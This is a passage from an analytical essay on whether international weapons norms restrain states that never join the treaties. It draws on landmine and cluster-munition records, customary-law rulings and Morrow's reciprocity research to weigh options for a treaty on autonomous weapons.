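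A more basic difficulty is that norms and military culture influence each other. Price and Tannenwald think moral opposition to gas was one reason armies never made it part of their culture. *Most humane of all weapons* describes culture shaping a norm in American air power. Between the wars, air-force officers committed themselves to precision bombing and justified it in the language of sparing civilians. This strengthened the norm of sparing civilians but also changed it, so that careful aiming came to matter more than how many civilians died. If culture and norms shape each other, Legro cannot treat them as rival causes and ask which had the greater effect.

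His comparison is still useful for autonomous weapons because a service's culture can be seen before a war. Its exercises, promotions, training manuals and budgets show what it expects to do. Ukraine created a separate branch for unmanned systems in 2024. Officers in such a branch have a professional reason to defend human approval if they earn promotion by keeping pilots in contact with their drones under jamming. If they earn it by needing fewer pilots, they will probably come to see approval as an obstacle, much as Dönitz's officers saw the order to surface.

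## Whether weapons norms restrain states that never joined

The naval limits of 1922 and 1930 worked for a while because the largest navies had accepted them. The United States, Russia and Israel may not join a treaty on autonomous weapons, and it would not bind them if they stayed out.

A norm could restrain a state outside a treaty in four ways. The rule may become customary law, which needs no signature. The weapon may acquire a stigma, so that using or selling it embarrasses a government. Allies and suppliers may make the rule a condition of working together. Or the state may hold back in the hope that its enemy will do the same. These influences produce different behavior. A government that feels the stigma denies or excuses what it does, one that responds to allies complies more when it needs them, and one that relies on reciprocity stops complying soon after its enemy does.

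### How custom forms and how a state can object

In 1969 the International Court of Justice ruled that a treaty rule for dividing the seabed did not bind West Germany, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it. The judges accepted that a treaty rule can become customary law, even within a few years, but found that this one had not. They required "extensive and virtually uniform" practice, including by the states whose interests the rule specially affects, and evidence that states followed the rule out of legal duty.

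It is unclear which states a rule on autonomous weapons would specially affect. Countries that make and use the weapons have an obvious claim to be counted, but so do countries whose people are attacked with them. If the makers count most, it will be hard to show that a customary rule exists when the United States, Russia and Israel oppose it.

A few violations do not necessarily stop a rule from forming. In its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state which breaks a rule but claims an exception tends to confirm the rule. Votes at the United Nations can also show whether states believe a rule binds them. In 1996 the court found that General Assembly resolutions calling the use of nuclear weapons illegal did not prove a customary ban, partly because so many states had voted against them or abstained. Only five states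 opposed the October 2026 resolution on autonomous weapons, but it called for negotiations, which suggests that most of its supporters do not think a specific rule binds them yet.

A state that wants to stay outside a customary rule has to object while the rule is still forming, make its objection clear to other states, and keep objecting. Norway benefited from such a record in 1951, when the International Court of Justice noted that Norway had always opposed the ten-mile limit Britain wanted to apply to Norwegian coastal waters.

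Turkey began building a record of this kind on the last day of the Geneva experts' session in September 2026. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, it said that its acceptance of the text "should not be understood as an acknowledgement" of settled customary law. It called the text a "technical reference" and repeated that it did not want the work to lead to a binding instrument. It also asked for its statement to appear in the record and on the convention's website.

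Turkey had a particular reason for caution because it has not joined Additional Protocol I of 1977, which contains many of the modern rules on targeting and requires legal reviews of new weapons. If other governments could cite the experts' "must" as proof of customary law, Turkey might be bound by rules from a treaty it had declined to join. Its statement makes it harder to use Turkey's consent as evidence of what states believe the law to be. One such statement cannot prevent a customary rule from forming, but Turkey's view would carry some weight because it makes and exports armed drones.

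The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law found a duty to take particular care when using landmines, but no general prohibition on antipersonnel mines. Any restraint among states outside the Mine Ban Treaty must therefore come mainly from stigma, allies or reciprocity.

### What non-members did about landmines

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. It has 162 members, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The United States, Russia, China and India never joined.

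*Norms without the great powers* (Bower, 2015) argues that a treaty like the ban on antipersonnel mines can still change what great powers do when they stay out of it. Bower treats international law as a social practice in which members come to expect certain conduct from every state, including those that never joined. The new rule also builds on older ones that the great powers accept, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from soldiers. A government that rejects the treaty therefore has to explain why its mines do not violate principles it claims to respect.

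The best source for testing this is *Landmine Monitor*, an annual survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which promoted the treaty. The table combines stockpile, production and export data from *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) with later findings on use and production from the 2026 edition.

| State | Recent use by its forces | Production | Exports | Stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
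| United States | Possible use of antivehicle mines in Iran, 2026 | Renounced in 2022, current position unclear | Moratorium from 1992, broken in 2024 | 3 million |
| Russia | Extensive in Ukraine since 2022 | Active | Has enacted a moratorium | 26.5 million |
| China | None reported | Not known to be active, but keeps the option | Has enacted a moratorium | "Less than" 5 million |
| India | None reported | Appears active | Has enacted a moratorium | 4–5 million (estimate) |

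Export restraint is the strongest evidence for Bower's argument. At least nine non-members have formally suspended exports of antipersonnel mines, and the campaign, which began its survey in 1999, had never conclusively documented a transfer between states before 2024. The treaty cannot have caused the United States to stop exporting mines, because it did so in 1992, five years before the treaty existed. Public pressure against mines was already growing by then. Stigma can apparently influence governments before a treaty exists, and the later treaty may have helped sustain it.

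Non-members' statements and votes also support Bower's argument. From 1997 to 2022, no state voted against the General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the ban. India, Pakistan, Cuba, Egypt, Iran and South Korea have said that they share the treaty's humanitarian aims but cannot join because of their security needs. They ask for an exception without disputing the standard. More than a dozen countries, including Turkey, voted for the resolution for some time before joining the treaty.

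The fall in stockpiles is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks. The campaign estimates that non-members held about 160 million antipersonnel mines in 1999 and may now hold fewer than 50 million. But it once put China's stock at 110 million, and China said in 2014 that it had fewer than 5 million. If the 1999 total included the old estimate, replacing it with China's figure could explain almost the whole fall. Nobody outside China knows how many mines it destroyed, how many never existed, or whether it counts a container full of small mines as one. Several non-members have destroyed old mines, but usually while clearing out obsolete ammunition, as armies do with weapons of all kinds.

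About 40 of the more than 50 countries that once made antipersonnel mines have stopped, including the non-members Egypt, Israel and Nepal. India has continued production. Its army reportedly received the first of 700,000 new "Nipun" mines at the end of 2021, although more recent government tenders show no sign of further large orders.

The United States came closest to obeying a treaty it refused to join. Apart from one munition in Afghanistan in 2002, its forces are not known to have used antipersonnel mines between 1991 and 2026. But the restraint depended on who was president. The campaign took the country off its list of producers in 2014, put it back in 2020 after President Trump loosened the policy, and removed it again in 2022 after President Biden tightened it. Biden's policy made an exception for the Korean peninsula, where American commanders thought mines mattered most. This fits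 the sceptics' view that states give up weapons they can spare.

### Russia's mines and the members that left

Any stigma Russia felt was too weak to stop it from using antipersonnel mines in a large war. It has used at least 13 types in Ukraine since February 2022, some made as recently as 2021. In 2024 it cast the only vote against the annual resolution, after abstaining for most of the treaty's life.

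One of these mines, the POM-3, comes close to an autonomous weapon that targets people. After a rocket scatters it, a seismic sensor detects footsteps and compares them with known patterns, and the mine then fires its warhead into the air. Its designers claimed in 2015 that it could tell soldiers from civilians. That claim warrants great caution because a farmer and an infantryman may walk in much the same way. Supporters of autonomous weapons make the same argument about better sensors, but the POM-3 was still deployed in a populated country.

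American policy changed too. On 20 November 2024, five days before the treaty's members met in Cambodia to review it, the Biden administration announced that it would send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, and on 2 December it announced a second shipment. In its 2022 policy, the administration had said that the United States would not help anyone outside Korea do what the treaty forbids. At least 29 countries and the European Union expressed concern, but the United States still sent the mines.

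The Trump administration reversed earlier limits on mine use in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*. Open-source researchers then found visual evidence that American aircraft may have scattered Gator mines in or near populated areas of Iran in March 2026. The evidence concerns antivehicle mines, which the landmine ban treaty allows. Gator dispensers normally carry antipersonnel mines as well, so the finding deserves more investigation, but it does not yet establish that the United States has resumed using antipersonnel mines, which the treaty bans.

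The treaty also lost members for the first time. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. The Baltic and Polish defence ministers said the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". According to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines, more than half the number Russia holds, and officials have mentioned exporting some to allies. Finland plans to make a million, starting in 2028.

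Military need explains these decisions less well than one would expect. Latvia's armed forces assessed withdrawal in January 2024 and advised against it. Their commander said that mines were not effective against mechanised infantry and that watching minefields around the clock would take a lot of people. The Finnish forces had said in 2022 that such mines were not a critical capability. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was no current need to withdraw, three months before the ministers recommended withdrawal.

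The governments may have learned something new about the threat, or wanted to reassure voters and impress Moscow. The repeated game used earlier to set out the sceptics' case suggests another reason. If Russia lays mines whatever Finland does, Finland gains no Russian restraint in return for its own, and even a small military benefit can be enough to justify withdrawing. The only reasons left to stay are stigma, pressure from allies and concern for its own civilians. Allied pressure also could have been stronger. At least 22 members voiced deep concern about the withdrawals, but the campaign called the public reaction "relatively muted".

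Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not let a state withdraw while it is fighting a war. On 18 July 2025 it told the United Nations that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty until the war with Russia ended. It argued that it had joined relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it, and that the invasion had fundamentally changed the circumstances.

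The campaign replies that the treaty forbids mines "under any circumstances", allows no reservations and was written for wartime. This seems right, since a ban on using a weapon would achieve little if war suspended it. The campaign also cites Article 73 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which leaves open how war affects treaties and so helps neither side much. Human Rights Watch reports that Ukraine has since acquired, made and used new antipersonnel mines, including some delivered by drones.

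Yet in April 2025 Ukraine still reported that it did not produce such mines. Volunteer groups had been raising money online to make 10,000 of them with 3D printers. The denial indicates that the stigma still affected what Kyiv was willing to say. But the stigma did not stop the mines from being made, and three months later the government made an open legal argument instead of denying production.

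In this case the outsider influenced the members. Russia never accepted the ban, and its conduct led six members away from full compliance, five of them by legal means. Bower's argument still describes the treaty's first 25 years fairly well, but it explains less about what happens when a great power uses the banned weapon on a large scale in a neighboring country. Elsewhere the treaty has continued to gain members slowly, including Lebanon, which joined during a conflict.

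### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, have followed a similar course. A group of states banned them in 2008 without the United States, Russia or China. From July 2023 the Biden administration repeatedly sent them to Ukraine, which is also outside the ban. Some reportedly passed through American stocks in Germany, which had joined the ban but said it had no control over them. Germany's treaty obligations therefore did little to stop the United States from moving the weapons.

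In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Thailand, which never joined, has admitted using cluster munitions, according to ICBL-CMC, a joint campaign against landmines and cluster munitions. The admission is a worse sign for the norm than a denial would have been.

But the ban on cluster munitions affected American industry, even though the United States had not changed its legal position. Textron, the last American company making the weapons, stopped in 2016 after orders fell and it had trouble getting approval for foreign sales. Washington had just held back deliveries to Saudi Arabia, which had used the weapons in Yemen.

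### Morrow's evidence on reciprocity

In a 2007 article, James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, tested reciprocity in compliance with the laws of war, using wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. He divided the laws into nine subjects, including prisoners, civilians, aerial bombing, war at sea, and chemical and biological weapons. For each subject and each pair of enemies, he and Hyeran Jo had graded each side's compliance on a four-step scale.

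Morrow found that each side's conduct tended to follow its enemy's, and followed it more closely when both had ratified the relevant treaty. This held for bad conduct as well as good, so joint ratification did not guarantee good behaviour. Ratification by only one side had little effect, except that democracies tended to comply better with treaties they had ratified. Compliance was best for chemical and biological weapons and worst for the treatment of civilians, where individual soldiers can commit violations without orders.

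His explanation is that under a treaty, both sides know in advance which acts count as violations and how the other is likely to respond. Without that common understanding, one army may use a tactic that it considers lawful but its enemy considers a crime, and set off retaliation by mistake.

These results probably overstate the effect of ratification, because governments that expect to comply with a treaty are keener to ratify it. A bitter war may also make both sides behave badly at once without either copying the other. The grades are based on histories that cover some wars much better than others, and the data end before the Mine Ban Treaty. By contrast, Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco found in 2006 that states that had ratified treaties protecting civilians killed no fewer of them than states that had not.

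A recent dispute between two members of the Mine Ban Treaty shows what joint membership can add. In July 2025, after mines had injured several of its soldiers, Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new ones along their border. Thailand recovered mines as evidence and used a treaty procedure to demand an explanation through the UN secretary-general. Cambodia said the mines were old, but a British specialist judged from photographs that they had been in the ground for a few months at most. Cambodia answered the formal request in October. The treaty did not prevent four days of heavy fighting, but both governments accepted that laying mines would be wrong and argued about the facts.

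Two members of a treaty on autonomous weapons could use the same procedure. But Thailand could photograph mines as evidence, whereas a state making an accusation after a drone strike would usually need the other side's launch records.

### What a treaty could change in exports, alliances and procurement

Morrow's evidence suggests that a treaty the United States, Russia and Israel had not joined would have little direct effect in a war involving any of them. It could have more effect in peacetime, through the countries that buy weapons from them or fight beside them.

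In November 2025, 42 parties to the CCW said they were ready to negotiate on the experts' draft, in a working paper published by the United Nations (2025). They included 17 of NATO's 32 members, among them Germany, France, Italy and Spain. The United States, Britain, Turkey, Poland and the three Baltic states were not on the list. Finland was included, although it was about to leave the Mine Ban Treaty.

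A treaty's effect on exports would depend on what it banned. Chile, a reported buyer of Israel's Harpy, was among the 42, but a ban limited to attacks on people would not affect that sale because the Harpy attacks radars. India and South Korea, also reported buyers, were not on the list. Israeli companies would lose sales only if important customers joined and the treaty covered the weapons they wanted. Members could also refuse to sell components to outsiders, but small computers and cameras have many civilian uses. Ukraine's military intelligence reported that a Russian drone contained an Nvidia module despite Western export controls.

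Procurement rules could reach further if members excluded companies as well as products. Suppose a manufacturer earns $100 million a year from treaty members and could earn another $30 million by selling a version that searches for human targets. If members ban only that version, the manufacturer can sell it elsewhere and sell members a restricted one, perhaps with a single setting changed. If members refuse to buy anything from a company that makes the banned version, the manufacturer would risk $100 million to gain $30 million.

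Investors can apply similar pressure. Norway's state fund excluded Singapore Technologies Engineering in 2002 because it made antipersonnel mines. Singapore has never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but in 2015 the company said it was no longer in that business. Such pressure works on firms that want foreign customers or capital, but it would have little effect on a Russian state factory.

A treaty on autonomous weapons could complicate alliances if it forbade members to help anyone use a banned weapon. A German officer in a joint headquarters with Americans, for example, might not know which tasks were lawful. Norway, Italy and Spain got the United States to remove antipersonnel mines from their territory, while Germany and Japan considered the American stocks on their territory to be outside their control. The cluster munitions convention expressly lets members join operations with non-members.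 A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably need a similar clause to attract NATO members, but the clause would weaken one of the main ways of influencing the United States.

Members would have the most influence if they let drones connect to shared networks only when a human must approve attacks on people. American forces could still use their own weapons when operating alone. But shared operations would become harder, and companies would have a reason to build the approval step into their standard product.

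### A consensus text or a treaty among willing states

Governments that prefer consensus can argue that only a text accepted by the United States and Russia could restrain them in war. Morrow's findings support this, since reciprocity works better when both enemies have accepted the rules. But seeking consensus weakens the text. The experts agreed in September 2026 only after deleting several safeguards, and Turkey joined the consensus while denying that the result had any new legal effect.

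A treaty among willing states could include a clear ban on autonomous attacks against people. E-International Relations' *Review*, which discusses Bower's 2017 book on the Mine Ban Treaty and the International Criminal Court, describes growing support for strong rules that only some states join over weaker rules that make concessions to everyone. But members would have to keep the strong rule even against an enemy that ignored it. Five countries have just refused to do that with mines, although the Latvian and Estonian armed forces had seen no need to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. These governments would probably be even less willing to accept such a limit on drones that work under jamming.

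Negotiators could respond by releasing members from the rule when they fight a state that breaks it. States attached such conditions to the Geneva Protocol on gas, and a similar condition might keep countries on Russia's border inside the treaty in peacetime. But their armies would then develop and train with the forbidden software in case they needed it. The Mine Ban Treaty avoids this by applying in all circumstances, but Ukraine's suspension shows that a member can suspend even such a treaty when it thinks complying is too dangerous.

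Negotiating a treaty outside the UN can also give states an argument for not joining. In 2024, 27 years after the Mine Ban Treaty, Egypt and Iran were still complaining that governments had negotiated it outside the United Nations, though they may have had other reasons for staying out. A treaty negotiated through the General Assembly would be less open to this complaint than one negotiated by invitation.

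Governments have both regulated landmines and banned them. In 1996 the parties to the CCW tightened their existing protocol on mines by consensus, and the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all accepted it. Of every 1,000 antipersonnel mines that an army scatters from a distance, at least 900 must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one may still work after 120 days. A year later, other governments adopted a complete ban. Membership of the weaker protocol has not kept Russia from contaminating vast areas of Ukraine with mines, so including a great power in an agreement does not guarantee its restraint.

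Willing states could sign a separate treaty on autonomous weapons that takes the experts' text as a minimum and adds a ban on using them to attack people. How many would do so is uncertain. The 42 governments asked specifically for negotiations "within the CCW", where the United States and Russia can block an agreement, and some may not want a treaty that their most important ally rejects.
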